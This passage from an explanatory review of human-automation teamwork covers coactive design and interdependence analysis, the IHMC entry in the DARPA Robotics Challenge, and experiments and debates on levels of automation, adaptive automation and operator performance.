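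Advocates of coactive design have since described the intermediate levels as joint work, with purely manual and purely automatic work as limiting cases. This narrower claim is easier to defend and still covers most of the scale, including level 9, where the operator depends on the computer to decide what to report.

Even the narrower claim might be too easy to satisfy, because soft dependencies are very common. A pedestrian could warn a passing cyclist about a pothole, but it would be odd to call them a team. If any possible improvement counts as interdependence, almost any human and machine would be interdependent, and a designer would learn very little from knowing that they are.

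*Who is Helping Whom?* (2025) gives a stricter definition. Two actions by different agents are interdependent if everything the earlier action *b* brings about is among the preconditions of the later action *a*, or in symbols, *add*(*b*) ⊆ *pre*(*a*). In the paper's example, one agent passes an onion to another. This counts as constructive interdependence if the onion contributes to the goal and the agents are not just passing it back and forth.

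In the valve example, this definition would cover level 5, because the computer cannot close the valve without the operator's approval. But it would miss the operator's chance to object at level 6, which is the main reason to choose that level over level 7. If the operator watches the countdown and sees no reason to object, the computer's action does not depend on any human action. The strict definition is useful for counting actual exchanges between agents, but a designer also has to provide for help that is rarely needed.

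The broad definition of interdependence becomes more informative if the designer has to specify what help one party gives the other. The general claim that the operator and the vehicle are interdependent is hard to disprove, but a specific claim, such as that the operator can recognise debris the vehicle's software misses, could easily be wrong and can be tested. Coactive design includes a method that requires this kind of detail.

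### How interdependence analysis works

In interdependence analysis, designers use a table to record who can do each part of a task and who can help. This is part of the first of three processes in coactive design, where designers identify the possible relationships. In the second, they select some of these relationships and build the means to support them. In the third, they evaluate how the changes affect everything else. In practice, they repeat the processes many times.

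Johnson and colleagues illustrate the method with a robot from Terrence Fong's 2001 research on remote driving. The robot could avoid obstacles but was not fully reliable at judging whether it could drive through them. A robot like this might, for example, mistake tall grass for rock and take a needless detour.

The analyst divides the task into subtasks and lists the capacities each one requires. For the driving robot, dealing with an obstacle requires sensing it, interpreting what it is, choosing a route and steering. Each capacity gets its own row because someone who can help with interpretation may be unable to help with steering.

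The analyst lists every possible arrangement of performer and supporters, even those that seem unlikely, because the aim at this stage is to find options. Each arrangement has one column for the party that performs the work and one for each party that might support it. With a robot and an operator, either the robot performs with the operator's support or the operator performs with the robot's, which makes two arrangements and four columns.

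**Colour-code each entry.** The colours mean different things for performers and supporters.

| Colour | In a performer's column | In a supporter's column |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it | Could make the work more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Could make it more reliable |
| Orange | Has some capacity, but not enough | Must help for the work to succeed |
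| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

A robot that usually recognises a coffee mug is rated yellow as a performer, and a person who can correct its mistakes is rated yellow as a supporter. If the robot can lift only 50 pounds and the load is heavier, the performer and supporter entries are both orange because the robot needs help. Orange in a supporter's column marks a hard dependency, while yellow and green mark soft ones.

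The red entries are a partial answer to the objection that everything counts as interdependence, because the performer has to work independently on any part of the task where every possible supporter is red.

The analyst then traces paths through the table from the first capacity to the last, choosing one workable arrangement in each row. Each complete path is a different way for the team to do the task. If the choices are independent, the number of paths is the product of the number of options in each row, so three rows with two options each give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 paths. A row with only one workable option is a bottleneck, because every path must use that option. A system with adjustable autonomy can switch among these paths.

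If the designers of the driving robot want the operator to help it interpret obstacles, the design must meet three requirements. The operator must be able to see the obstacle (observability). The robot must reliably ask before it goes ahead, so that the operator knows when to expect a question (predictability). The operator's answer must affect where the robot drives (directability). The requirements would be different if the designers wanted the operator to steer instead.

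Designers turn the requirements into features. Fong's solution used a handheld computer. When the robot was uncertain, the device displayed a picture of the obstacle with a yes-or-no question, and the reply determined what the robot did next. If no reply came in time, the robot decided for itself. Another designer might meet the same requirements by letting the operator mark safe ground on a map.

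These features also depend on the software beneath the interface. To ask for help at the right moment, the robot's software has to estimate how certain it is, and its route planner has to be able to pause and accept an answer. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* lists eight qualities that Bradshaw, Feltovich and Johnson want in a machine that works with people, including a related one, knowing its own limitations. An engineer who leaves the interface until the end may find that the underlying software cannot support these features.

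The designers then evaluate the new features, since each may change other rows of the table. For example, the hose script automated the grasp but removed the operator's opportunity to check it.

### Planning footsteps for a humanoid robot

The contest with the hose was the first phase of the DARPA Robotics Challenge, which the US military's research agency organised to encourage the development of robots for disasters. In another of its tasks, a remote operator had to walk a simulated humanoid robot across mud, hills and debris. The robot, Atlas, had 28 powered joints, a stereo camera and a laser range finder. Signals between the operator and the robot took at least half a second to get through the network.

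The IHMC team applied interdependence analysis to the walking task, and *Interdependence as a Framework for Common Ground in Joint activity* includes their table. The version below is much simpler. Its last row follows what the team said about balance, while the colours in the other rows are illustrative.

| Required capacity | Robot performs | Operator supports | Operator performs | Robot supports |
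|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sense the ground | Green | Red | Orange | Orange |
| Judge which ground is safe | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow |
| Place the footsteps | Yellow | Yellow | Yellow | Green |
| Take the steps and keep balance | Yellow | Red | Red | Red |

The first row has a hard dependency, because the operator can understand a picture of the ground but can see it only through the robot's sensors. In the second row, the operator and the robot can both judge whether the ground is safe, and both can make mistakes, so each could improve the other's reliability. The third row is similar, except that when the operator places the footsteps, the robot mainly adds speed, since software can lay out a line of steps faster than a person can.

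The last row is a bottleneck. A robot that starts to topple needs a correction well before an operator half a second away could send one. The team concluded that the operator could contribute little to balance and worked hard to make the walking algorithm reliable. In this case, an approach that emphasises interdependence led the engineers to make the robot more independent.

The table allows 16 ways of crossing the ground, if the choice in one row does not restrict the choice in another. In each of the two middle rows, either party can work alone or with the other's help, which makes four options per row. The first and last rows have one option each, because the robot's sensors are always necessary and the robot always does the walking. On flat ground, the robot might plan and take the steps while the operator only watches. On a slope covered in debris, the operator might pick the safe ground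 and correct the steps that the robot proposes.

To help with planning, the operator has to see the robot's planned footsteps and which of them look dangerous, and has to be able to change the plan. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition's *DARPA Robotics Challenge (DRC)* (2017) shows how the team met these requirements. The interface displayed the planned footsteps on a map of the ground that the software built from laser scans, and coloured them by how dangerous the software rated them. The operator could drag a ring at the end of the path to change the destination. The ring also controlled which way the robot faced, so the operator could make it walk sideways or backwards.

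The displayed footsteps made the robot's plan observable and its next movements predictable, and the ring made the plan directable. To support these features, the planning software had to accept a new destination, fit the steps to the map and estimate the danger of each step.

The planner always laid its footsteps along straight lines. This simple method was enough even in a field of debris, because an operator who saw an obstacle could move the destination and take the robot around it in stages. The team had considered automatic obstacle avoidance but decided against it because it relied heavily on the robot's perception and was likely to be fragile.

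Describing the same design with a level of automation would be much quicker. If the robot proposes footsteps and waits for the operator's consent, the choice of footsteps is at level 5. In the four-stage model, the robot would also have a high level for acquiring information and carrying out the steps.

But a very different interface could have the same levels. It might show only the destination and the prompt "Walk there?" The operator could then refuse a bad plan, but could not see that the fourth step was on loose rubble or move that step. The level also does not show why the operator should help with planning and leave balance to the robot, whereas the table shows that the reason is the half-second delay.

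The level does include one fact missing from the coloured table, that the robot may not walk without consent. The colours record each party's abilities but not its permissions. Johnson and colleagues' definition of interdependence covers authority as well as capacity, so designers can and should add such rules to the requirements separately.

### The costs of the method

Interdependence analysis depends on expert judgement, especially in the colour coding. Yellow covers every performer that can do a job but is not completely reliable, so a robot that recognises a mug 99 times out of 100 could get the same colour as one that recognises it 70 times. Experts may also disagree about whether a machine is unreliable (yellow) or lacks some of the capacity (orange). After they agree on the colours, they still have to invent suitable features, a task that Johnson and colleagues expect to remain "more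 of an art than a science".

The colours also go out of date. A new sensor can change an orange cell to green, and rain can turn a green one yellow. Johnson and colleagues tell designers to revise the table as the design develops, so the analysis takes continuing work.

The table grows quickly with the size of the team. If each of *n* parties could perform every part of the task with the support of all the others, the table would need *n* arrangements of *n* columns each, or *n*² columns. A team of two would need four columns and a team of five would need 25. For the team of five, a task with 40 required capacities would have 1,000 entries, and the analyst might need separate colours for day and night. Designers can shrink the table by grouping people into roles or leaving out arrangements that nobody would use, but either shortcut could hide an option that the full table might have revealed.

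*A Design Trajectory Map of Human-AI Collaborative Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2024) criticises coactive design for its lack of robustness and security considerations. The criticism is brief, but one possible problem is that an intruder who gets into the system could redirect a robot with the same control the operator uses. A designer who adds directability therefore has to decide who may use it and how the robot will recognise them.

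Despite these drawbacks, other researchers have taken up the method. *Interdependence Analysis in collaborative robot applications from a joint cognitive functional perspective* (Adriaensen, Berx and colleagues, 2022) uses it to study robots that work alongside people. The thesis *A System for Fast, Resilient, and Adaptable Loco-Manipulation Behaviors on Humanoid Robots* (2026) bases its interfaces for creating and supervising robot behaviours on coactive design. These uses show that engineers find the approach practical, but evidence from experiments and competitions is needed to show whether it makes teams perform better.

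Interdependence analysis also produces no overall score, which makes it less useful for comparing finished products. A fire service choosing between two robots might learn that one accepts help with planning but not grasping, while the other accepts help with grasping but not planning. Converting the colours to numbers and averaging them would assume that every row matters equally, which is the same fault as averaging levels across stages. The fire service would have to decide which kind of help its crews are most likely to need, based on what they do at a fire.

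## Experiments on levels and human performance

A level of automation leaves out much of what an interdependence analysis records, but it could still be useful if it predicted how well people perform. Similarly, a temperature reading leaves out nearly everything about a patient, but nurses take it because it helps them judge who is getting worse.

Experimenters can test levels in a similar way, by building several versions of a system that differ in how much the machine does, having people work with them, and comparing the results. The main prediction is that more automation improves people's performance while it works but worsens it when it fails. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. One of their examples is software that helps surgeons keep their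 bearings during an operation. Surgeons with a more automated version should work faster and more accurately, with less effort, as long as the software is right. If it makes a mistake, their performance should suffer more than that of surgeons who had less help.

### Combining 18 experiments

Members of the same group tested the prediction in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a study that combines the results of earlier ones. They found 18 experiments since 1990 that compared at least two degrees of automation, where higher levels and later stages both count as more automation. The results were hard to combine because one team might have timed how quickly people identified a fault while another counted correct decisions, and few teams had reported how large their effects were. The researchers therefore converted the results to ranks.

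When an experiment compared three versions of a system, the researchers ranked the versions 1, 2 and 3 by degree of automation. They then ranked how well people performed with each version, treating two versions as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. If people did best with the most automated version and the other two did not differ significantly, the most automated version received a performance rank of 3 and the others each received 1.5.

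From the two sets of ranks they calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. It considers every pair of versions. A pair agrees if people performed better with the more automated version and disagrees if they performed worse. When there are ties, the formula is

τ = (*A* − *D*) / √(*P*₁ × *P*₂)

where *A* is the number of agreeing pairs, *D* is the number of disagreeing pairs, *P*₁ is the number of pairs that differ in automation and *P*₂ is the number that differ in performance. The example has three pairs, of which two agree and one is a tie in performance, so tau is 2 / √(3 × 2), or about 0.82. A tau of 1 means that more automation always went with better performance, and −1 means that it always went with worse.

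The researchers averaged the taus from the separate experiments. The table gives their main results, including return-to-manual performance, which is how well people do a task when the automation stops and they must take over.

| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | Reported p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 | 0.0005 |
| Return-to-manual performance | 9 | −0.337 | 0.031 |
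| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.294 | 0.049 |

All four averages are in the direction the lumberjack effect predicts, but only the benefit to routine performance is consistent. It appeared in 12 of the 16 experiments that measured it. More automation made return-to-manual performance worse in 5 of 9 experiments. Situation awareness fell in 5 of 11, did not change in 4, and improved in 2.

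The p-values also make the evidence look stronger than it is. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least this extreme if automation had no effect. The researchers used one-tailed tests, which count only results in the predicted direction and so give half the p-value of a two-tailed test. With two-tailed tests, only routine performance would pass the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value for workload also seems to be a mistake, because the researchers report a test statistic of *t* = −1.28 from 12 experiments, which corresponds to a one-tailed p-value of about 0.11.

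Ranks discard the size of an effect. If an experiment compares only two versions, its tau must be 1, 0 or −1, whether automation saves the operator a second or an hour. Small experiments often miss real differences, so they tend to produce zeros.

For the debate about levels, the meta-analysis's biggest limitation is that its ranks only have meaning within a single experiment. The second most automated versions of a surgical aid and a drone controller share only their rank. A designer can reasonably conclude from the meta-analysis that adding automation to a particular system will probably improve routine work and may make failures harder to handle. But someone who knows only that an unfamiliar system is at level 6 can't conclude much about how its operators will perform.

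### The boundary between analysis and choice

The experiments often disagreed, so the researchers looked for an explanation. Of the factors they considered, only the stage of automation seemed to matter. The others were whether the participants were students or experts, how many tasks they had to do at once, and how the displays presented the automation.

In six experiments, the less automated versions helped people understand a situation and the more automated ones also helped them choose or carry out an action. Among these six, the average tau for routine performance was 0.68, compared with 0.51 for all the experiments. For return-to-manual performance it was −0.90, compared with −0.34. The researchers concluded that people become much more vulnerable to a failure once the machine takes over some or all of the choice.

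Their explanation is that people keep a better grasp of a situation if they have to choose what to do about it. A doctor who gets a diagnosis from a program but picks the treatment still has to think about how the patient's condition fits each option. If the program also picks the treatment, the doctor can approve it without much of that thinking, and will be less prepared when the program fails.

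This is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 rests on very little evidence. Only two of the six experiments contributed a score for return-to-manual performance, one of about −0.82 and one of −1. The same three researchers ran both, and two of them also worked on the meta-analysis. The search for the boundary also came after the results were known, when it is easier to find a chance pattern. The boundary is therefore a good hypothesis to test in new experiments, but it is not settled enough for designers to treat as fact.

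*Task partitioning effects in semi-automated human–machine system performance* (2014) provides some related evidence from a simulated attack task. In the partly automated condition, the computer found and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. Pilots made more tracking errors when they did everything by hand than with either level of automation, but they responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. This fits the idea that people stay more alert when they keep the final decision, although monitoring while the automation works is different from taking over after it fails.

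If the boundary is real, it changes the 1990s advice that intermediate levels are the best compromise. The 2014 researchers found no such optimum, since each step up seemed to bring some additional risk. They recommended instead that people keep some part in choosing and carrying out actions where a takeover might be dangerous. Their recommendation concerns which work to leave with people, which is consistent with the critics' view that the amount of automation is not a sufficient guide.

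### Students and professionals

Jamieson and Skraaning objected in 2018 that the meta-analysis said little about the people who run power stations or fly aircraft. Students were the participants in all but four of the 18 experiments, and most had learned a laboratory task in a few hours. The remaining four gave these results:

| Participants | Routine performance | Return-to-manual performance | Situation awareness |
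|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel planning drone routes, which was not their specialty | −0.816 | No score | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel supervising several drones in a futuristic scenario | 0 | No score | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots | 1 | No score | No score |

More automation clearly improved routine performance in only one of these experiments, and made it worse in another. None of the scores show the loss of situation awareness or the difficulty taking over that the lumberjack effect predicts. Jamieson and Skraaning therefore saw little evidence that the level of automation could predict performance in complex work. They added that removing the four experiments would probably make the meta-analysis better at predicting how students perform in laboratories.

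The objection is a good reason not to apply the averages directly to a control room. It doesn't show that professionals are immune to the lumberjack effect, because only the air traffic controllers have a score for taking over by hand. The pilots may even be a counterexample, since the meta-analysis's introduction cites their experiment as support for the trade-off, including worse performance when the automation failed. However, the table of results includes only their routine performance.

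### Licensed operators in a nuclear simulator

To get better evidence, Jamieson and Skraaning went back to experiments from the Halden Reactor Project, a research programme in Norway with realistic simulators of nuclear plant control rooms. They presented four of these studies in 2018 and published the most important one in 2019. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, the 2018 talk, describes how the results gradually turned them against levels.

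In the most important study, conducted in 2002, eight crews of licensed operators worked on a full-scale simulator with a computerised system that helped them run test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. The crews worked under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation of the procedures. The experimenters varied the order so that practice would not favour any condition. In the difficult part of the scenario, a valve failed to close and the crew had to deal with it.

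| Measure | Effect of more automation |
|---|---|
| Response time | No significant effect |
| Task performance | No significant effect |
| Workload | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Improved: *F*(3, 63) = 2.68, *p* = 0.05 |
| Operators' own ratings of being out of the loop | Changed in the direction that the lumberjack effect predicts: *F*(3, 63) = 5.12, *p* < 0.01 |

A test for a steady trend in situation awareness showed an improvement with a large effect size. The partial eta squared was 0.30, meaning that the trend accounted for about 30 percent of the variation left after allowing for other factors. This improvement contradicts the lumberjack effect, and Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the effect had "little to offer designers" of complex systems.

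Their other studies are less direct. In an earlier experiment with automated procedures at a simulator owned by the French electricity company EDF, more automation made routine work more efficient but had no detectable effect on situation awareness, workload or performance after failures. Most participants were engineers, although the talk's summary table lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the automated procedures, so they may not have relied on the procedures enough for a failure to affect their performance.

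In a 2009 study, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power, and operators stepped in when something failed. The researchers searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of events and narrowed these to 17 probable cases. After specialists examined the cases, the researchers concluded that performance had not declined as expected. But the study had no condition with less automation for comparison, so it can't show whether the level of automation made any difference.

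The 1998 study is the most interesting for the argument about measurement. Three specialists designed six realistic scenarios and classified each by how automated it was. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to confirm the classifications from the simulator's records. They counted the actions of automatic controllers, safety protections and programs, and subtracted the actions that operators took over by hand. They also measured how long each kind of activity lasted. None of the formulas matched the specialists' judgement, and different formulas put the scenarios in such different orders that Jamieson and Skraaning could justify almost any classification by choosing the right formula.

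This is a practical example of how you often can't tell from a ranking which of two systems is more automated. Its scope is limited, because each scenario was a long episode in which many devices and people acted at once. Endsley, who sets a level separately for each function, would not expect a single level to describe such an episode. But it is strong evidence against assigning one level to the operation of a whole plant.

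### The reply by Wickens and colleagues

Wickens and colleagues welcomed an experiment with real operators, and agreed that the meta-analysis had too few of them. They argued, however, that the 2002 study did not test the lumberjack effect, mainly because the valve in the simulator failed while the software that helped the operators kept working. The effect concerns what happens when automation that people rely on breaks down or gives bad advice. One would expect people to cope with a broken valve at least as well when they have more help.

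A proper test would have made the software itself fail, for example by having it recommend a wrong step or omit a warning about a dangerous pressure. Jamieson and Skraaning's results don't rule out the possibility that the operators with the most automation would then have been the slowest to notice.

The measure of situation awareness was also unusual. Operators judged how important various plant readings were in the current situation, whereas more common methods have them report the current values. Wickens and colleagues point out that an operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. General knowledge of the plant would help with the importance ratings, so a good score might partly reflect training. In their 2018 talk, Jamieson and Skraaning had defended the measure by saying that it responded to changes in the scenario and had worked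 well in another experiment. That shows that the measure detects something, but not whether it detects the awareness that people need to take over from a machine.

With eight crews, the study may also have been too small to detect a difference in how they handled the failure. A non-significant result is weak evidence that there is no effect unless the researchers can show that they would probably have detected one. The study also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether automation gave the operators a benefit that might offset any later harm to their performance.

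Wickens and colleagues also thought that Jamieson and Skraaning had given too little weight to the operators' own ratings of how out of the loop they felt, which moved in the predicted direction. But people can feel less involved without performing worse, and these crews did not do worse on the performance measures.

Together, these criticisms are enough to reject the claim that the study refutes the lumberjack effect. They are not evidence that the effect applies to licensed operators, and Wickens and colleagues call that question open. The 2002 study still has some value for a plant designer, because valves do stick and automating the procedures did not seem to make the crews worse at dealing with a stuck valve.

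### What counts as an automation failure

The disagreement over the valve led to a wider debate about what an automation failure is. In 2023, Skraaning and Jamieson proposed a taxonomy of failures that broadened the usual definition, and several researchers published responses the following year in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making*.

Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, broadens the concept of automation failure further by placing failures within a system of many people and machine components, of which the automation is only one. On this view, asking whether the valve or the software failed in the nuclear simulator is too narrow, since the result depends on how the whole control room responds. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, warns that the concept becomes less useful as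 the system's boundaries expand, and sees benefits in allowing several definitions.

The right definition may also depend on its purpose. In *Framing Automation and Human Error*, van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024) explain that the 2023 taxonomy sorts failures by the visible symptoms of design problems, to help people design training scenarios. They propose adding a second classification, based on a well-known distinction between acting from practised skill, following rules and reasoning from knowledge. This would help an instructor, because a pilot who applies the wrong rule needs different training from one who has never understood the system.

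*Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) is the most important response for the argument about levels. It uses aviation examples to argue that automation can perform as designed and still contribute to a safety event because the crew did not understand what it was doing. Human factors specialists should therefore concentrate on how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour. Suppose the nuclear software marks a step as complete once it has sent the command to close a valve. If the valve sticks, the software has worked as designed, but the operator believes the valve is closed.

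Experiments in which the automation suddenly stops do not test for this kind of misunderstanding. The misunderstanding also has little to do with the level of automation. Two programs could carry out the same steps and need the same approval, while only one checks the valve's actual position and displays it. They differ in observability, one of the requirements in coactive design.

In the slides for a 2021 talk for NASA, Wickens repeated that a higher degree of automation brings greater problems when the automation fails, but added that transparency can reduce those problems by supporting situation awareness. If that is right, designers need to know both the degree of automation and what the interface shows to predict how people will cope with a failure.

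### When the division of work changes during the task

Most of the experiments described so far kept the division of work fixed until something went wrong. Adjustable autonomy changes that division during the task, which might give people the benefits of automation while keeping them involved in the work. For example, a drone operator could let the software search for targets during a busy period and take over again when the workload drops.

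In adaptive automation, the trigger for changing the level of automation can be event-based, as in the F-16 that recovers itself when it is about to hit the ground. It can also be state-based, using signs of the operator's condition such as pupil size or heart rate, or performance-based, as when the automation takes over a search after the operator misses several targets.

Johnson (2025), in *Teaming With Technology*, combined 35 studies of adaptive automation from 2000 to 2025. Johnson reports the effects as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two averages in standard deviations, adjusted for small samples. Task performance improved by about 0.35, safety and failure handling by about 0.30, and trust by about 0.40. Workload fell by about 0.50. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.50 means roughly 69 percent of people with adaptive automation would have a lower workload than the average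 person without it.

Johnson's notation marks these figures as approximate. The confidence intervals for performance, safety and workload also look rounded, because all three are exactly 0.50 wide even though the studies did not all measure the same outcomes. Johnson included studies in which either the system or the human could change the division of work, and compared this arrangement with either fixed automation or manual control. Some of the fall in workload could therefore come from having any automation. The average also can't show whether it is better for the system or the human to start the change.

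Sauer and colleagues compared adaptive automation with adaptable automation, in which the human initiates changes in the automation. According to Johnson's summary, neither clearly improved performance more than the other in a low-stress setting. Under high stress, people with adaptable automation used more active strategies and were more confident. Performance-based triggers sometimes left people more tired and anxious than event-based triggers or adaptable control did.

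Across the 35 studies, state-based triggers produced the largest gains and performance-based triggers the smallest and least consistent. Johnson suggests that people experience a performance-based trigger as a correction. An operator who has just missed a target and feels able to recover may resent the machine taking over, or worry that it will do so again. Some newer systems wait until performance has dropped and workload is high before taking over. Alternatively, the machine can offer help and let the operator decide whether to accept it.

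These results support the critics' view that a level leaves out factors that affect operators. Two machines could switch between the same two levels equally often but affect their operators differently, because one switches at the operator's request and the other after a mistake. However, experiments comparing adaptive with adaptable automation usually change more than who decides to switch. Operators who control the switch may use the automation at different times or for longer. Experimenters could separate these effects by recording when one group chose to switch and imposing the same timings on another group.

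Some evidence also favours levels. In a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley, how much work people completed on the primary task depended mainly on the level of automation. Letting the level change over time improved their performance on a secondary monitoring task.

Few researchers have studied how people's skills change over time. None of Johnson's 35 studies measured whether people kept their skills long term, and only two had people do the task by hand afterwards. One of these found no difference between adaptive and fixed automation, and the other found a slight decline after adaptive automation. An operator who uses a system for years might therefore lose the ability to take over, even if every short experiment shows an improvement.

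### Consent and transparency in an Army experiment

The US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory tested two features of handing a task between a person and a machine: whether the pilot had a say in the handoff, and how much the display explained. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026; report dated November 2025) describes the experiment, in which 24 Army aviators performed a standard laboratory task that combines four activities, such as monitoring a system, on one screen. A computer model estimated each pilot's workload, and its estimates determined when automation should take over part of the work.

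Each pilot completed four sessions, one for each combination of handoff and display type, so differences in ability between pilots could not explain the results. Handoffs were either voluntary, meaning the automation needed the pilot's consent, or forced. The display was either transparent, showing what the automation was doing and why, or opaque. The researchers measured workload, situation awareness and trust with questionnaires, performance data, eye tracking and other physiological signals.

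As their supporters would expect, voluntary handoffs improved pilots' understanding of the situation when a task changed hands (*p* < 0.001, η² = 0.58). Pilots also relied on the automation more appropriately and spent less time checking tasks that it was already handling.

The transparent display raised workload (*p* = 0.002), although the researchers had expected it to do the opposite, and pilots became less efficient at managing the tasks and monitoring the system. With the opaque display, pilots were better at understanding the situation and anticipating what would happen next (*p* = 0.005). Transparency alone did not significantly increase trust. The best combination was an opaque display with voluntary handoffs, and the worst was a transparent display with forced ones.

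This is hard to reconcile with the common recommendation, which Johnson also makes, that adaptive automation should show what it is doing and preferably why. One possible reason is that explanations take time to read, and these pilots already had four activities to watch. They could do their own part without knowing why the computer had taken over another. An operator who has to diagnose a stuck valve might gain much more from an explanation. Vogl and colleagues recommend opaque displays by default, with explanations at selected times or when the pilot asks for them.

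The experiment supports levels of automation more than critics might expect. Sheridan and Verplank designed their scale to describe a single decision, such as whether to hand over a task. This decision is at level 5 when handoffs are voluntary, because the computer acts only with the pilot's consent, and at level 7 or above when they are forced. Changing the level greatly affected how well pilots understood the situation, so the level was informative for this one decision.

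But the level does not describe the display, which had the larger influence on workload. The effect of requiring consent also depended partly on what the pilot could see. A designer who knew the level of the handoff decision but not the type of display could not have predicted the pilots' workload.

The experiment has the same weakness as much of the earlier research, even though its participants were professionals. They did a laboratory task rather than flying a helicopter, and mistakes had no serious consequences. The study also examined the transfer of work between a person and automation that the system could use when needed. It did not establish how well the pilots would have coped if the automation had failed without warning.

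## Tests of coactive design in team tasks and robot competitions

Most of the experiments described so far measured how people respond when a machine does more or less of the work, but advocates of coactive design claim that engineers who start from interdependence build better systems. The ideal test of this claim would give similar engineers the same problem and have only some of them use the method. The best-known evidence is less direct and consists of a small experiment on what happens when designers neglect interdependence, and the results of a robot competition in which one team used coactive design.

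### Delivering blocks with a software partner

In *Autonomy and Interdependence in Human-Agent-Robot Teams*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2012) had 24 students at Delft University of Technology play a computer game with a software partner. The two had to collect coloured blocks from nine rooms and deliver them in a set order. Neither player could see the other, or any blocks outside the room it was in. The researchers ensured that the partner never made a mistake, so no student could do badly by trusting a faulty machine.

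Each student played once under each of four conditions, which gave the partner a growing share of the work.

| Condition | What the student told the partner to do | What the partner decided |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Single actions, such as going to a room or picking up a block | Nothing |
| 2 | Combined actions, such as going to a room and entering it | Nothing |
| 3 | Find a colour or deliver one | Where to search |
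| 4 | Achieve the goal | Everything, including which block to fetch next |

The researchers used Sheridan and Verplank's levels to rank the conditions. The levels were little help with conditions 1 and 2, because the partner made no decisions in either, so the researchers added a second measure, neglect tolerance, which is how long a person can ignore a robot before it stops being productive.

The partner reported only that it had finished a task, so the student did not know which block it was carrying or which rooms it had searched. Johnson and colleagues left this information out on purpose. They predicted that without it, a more autonomous partner would take less work to manage but be harder to follow, and that the team's performance would eventually suffer.

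The students' rankings of the four conditions confirmed the predictions about workload and awareness. In the table below, a test statistic above 7.815 means the rankings differ more than chance would easily explain. The last column, added here, shows how far the students agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). It is each statistic divided by 72, the highest value possible with 24 people and four conditions.

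| What the students ranked | Result | Test statistic | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How demanding the partner was | Less demanding with more autonomy | 34.225 | 0.48 |
| How aware they were of its current and future actions | Less aware with more autonomy | 49.700 | 0.69 |
| Which partner they would like to play with again | Condition 3 was the favourite | 22.150 | 0.31 |

The evidence on performance is weaker. The average time to finish improved with autonomy and then got worse, as predicted, but the differences were not significant (*p* = 0.20). Times varied by about 160 seconds from run to run, while a mistake such as fetching a block the team did not need might add 30 seconds. Johnson and colleagues add that condition 4 was not the fastest for 83 percent of the students, but the expected figure would be 75 percent if all four conditions were equally good, a difference of only two students.

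There were clearer signs of poor coordination in condition 4. The two players sometimes carried blocks of the same colour, which rarely happened in the other conditions, and the partner blocked the student from entering a room far more often. This was partly due to the experiment's design, because the partner chose its own blocks only in condition 4. When the researchers asked which team had performed best, 63 percent of the students picked condition 3 and only 17 percent picked condition 4. One student liked condition 3 because it was "automatic, but still have control".

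The experiment is good evidence that a capable machine is hard to work with if it takes over the planning and doesn't tell anyone what it is doing. It can't show that coactive design solves the problem, because none of the conditions supplied the missing information. A fifth condition could have kept the partner fully autonomous but had it announce which block it was going to fetch. If students had preferred that to condition 3, we would know that they had mainly lacked information, but if they had still preferred condition 3, they may have wanted to be in charge of the plan.

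### The virtual round of the DARPA Robotics Challenge

The DARPA Robotics Challenge was a much harder test. The Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), which did much of the work on coactive design, based its entry on the method. In the virtual round in June 2013, each team operated a simulated Atlas robot. Twenty-six teams from eight countries qualified, although IHMC's final report gives the number of teams as 22.

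The robot had to walk over rough ground, connect a hose and open a valve, and drive a car. Teams attempted five versions of each task, which they had not seen before, with 30 minutes for each attempt. The 15 attempts were worth 60 points in total. These were the top five teams:

| Team | Points | Falls |
|---|---|---|
| IHMC | 52 | 12 |
| Worcester Polytechnic Institute | 39 | 12 |
| Massachusetts Institute of Technology | 34 | 20 |
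| TRACLabs | 30 | 19 |
| NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and partners | 29 | 22 |

IHMC scored a third more points than the runner-up. Johnson and colleagues credit the operator's ability to recover from problems by trying another approach. Every team had the same simulated robot, so better hardware can't explain the lead. IHMC's robot also fell as often as the runner-up's, so the lead wasn't simply due to fewer falls.

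The hose task shows how the team's interdependence table affected the design. The operator could easily recognise the hose on video, so instead of writing recognition software, the engineers had the operator drag a virtual hose into place on the screen to tell the robot where the real one was. The team rated both the robot and the operator in the table as able but not fully reliable at positioning the hand, so the engineers supported both. The operator could move a virtual arm to the desired position, and the virtual arm turned red if the real one could not reach it.

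Operators used the virtual arm for 99 percent of their arm commands in the five hose runs. For the other one percent, they moved the robot's joints individually, a slower method that the engineers had kept as an alternative. According to Johnson and colleagues, the team would have failed three of the five runs without individual joint control, though an engineer who judged features by how often people used them would probably have removed it.

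The final version of the team's scripts, which the operator could correct, also proved useful. In the hose task, the operator ran 50 scripts and intervened in half of them. Eight scripts failed, but each time the operator found another way to continue. If the scripts had been the only way to do the work, any of these failures could have ended a run.

These figures show that the features were useful, but not that the engineers needed interdependence tables to think of them. Johnson and colleagues concede that a creative designer could have come up with the same features without coactive design. They argue that the method has an advantage because other designers can repeat it and use it to judge their ideas.

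### Falls at the Trials and Finals

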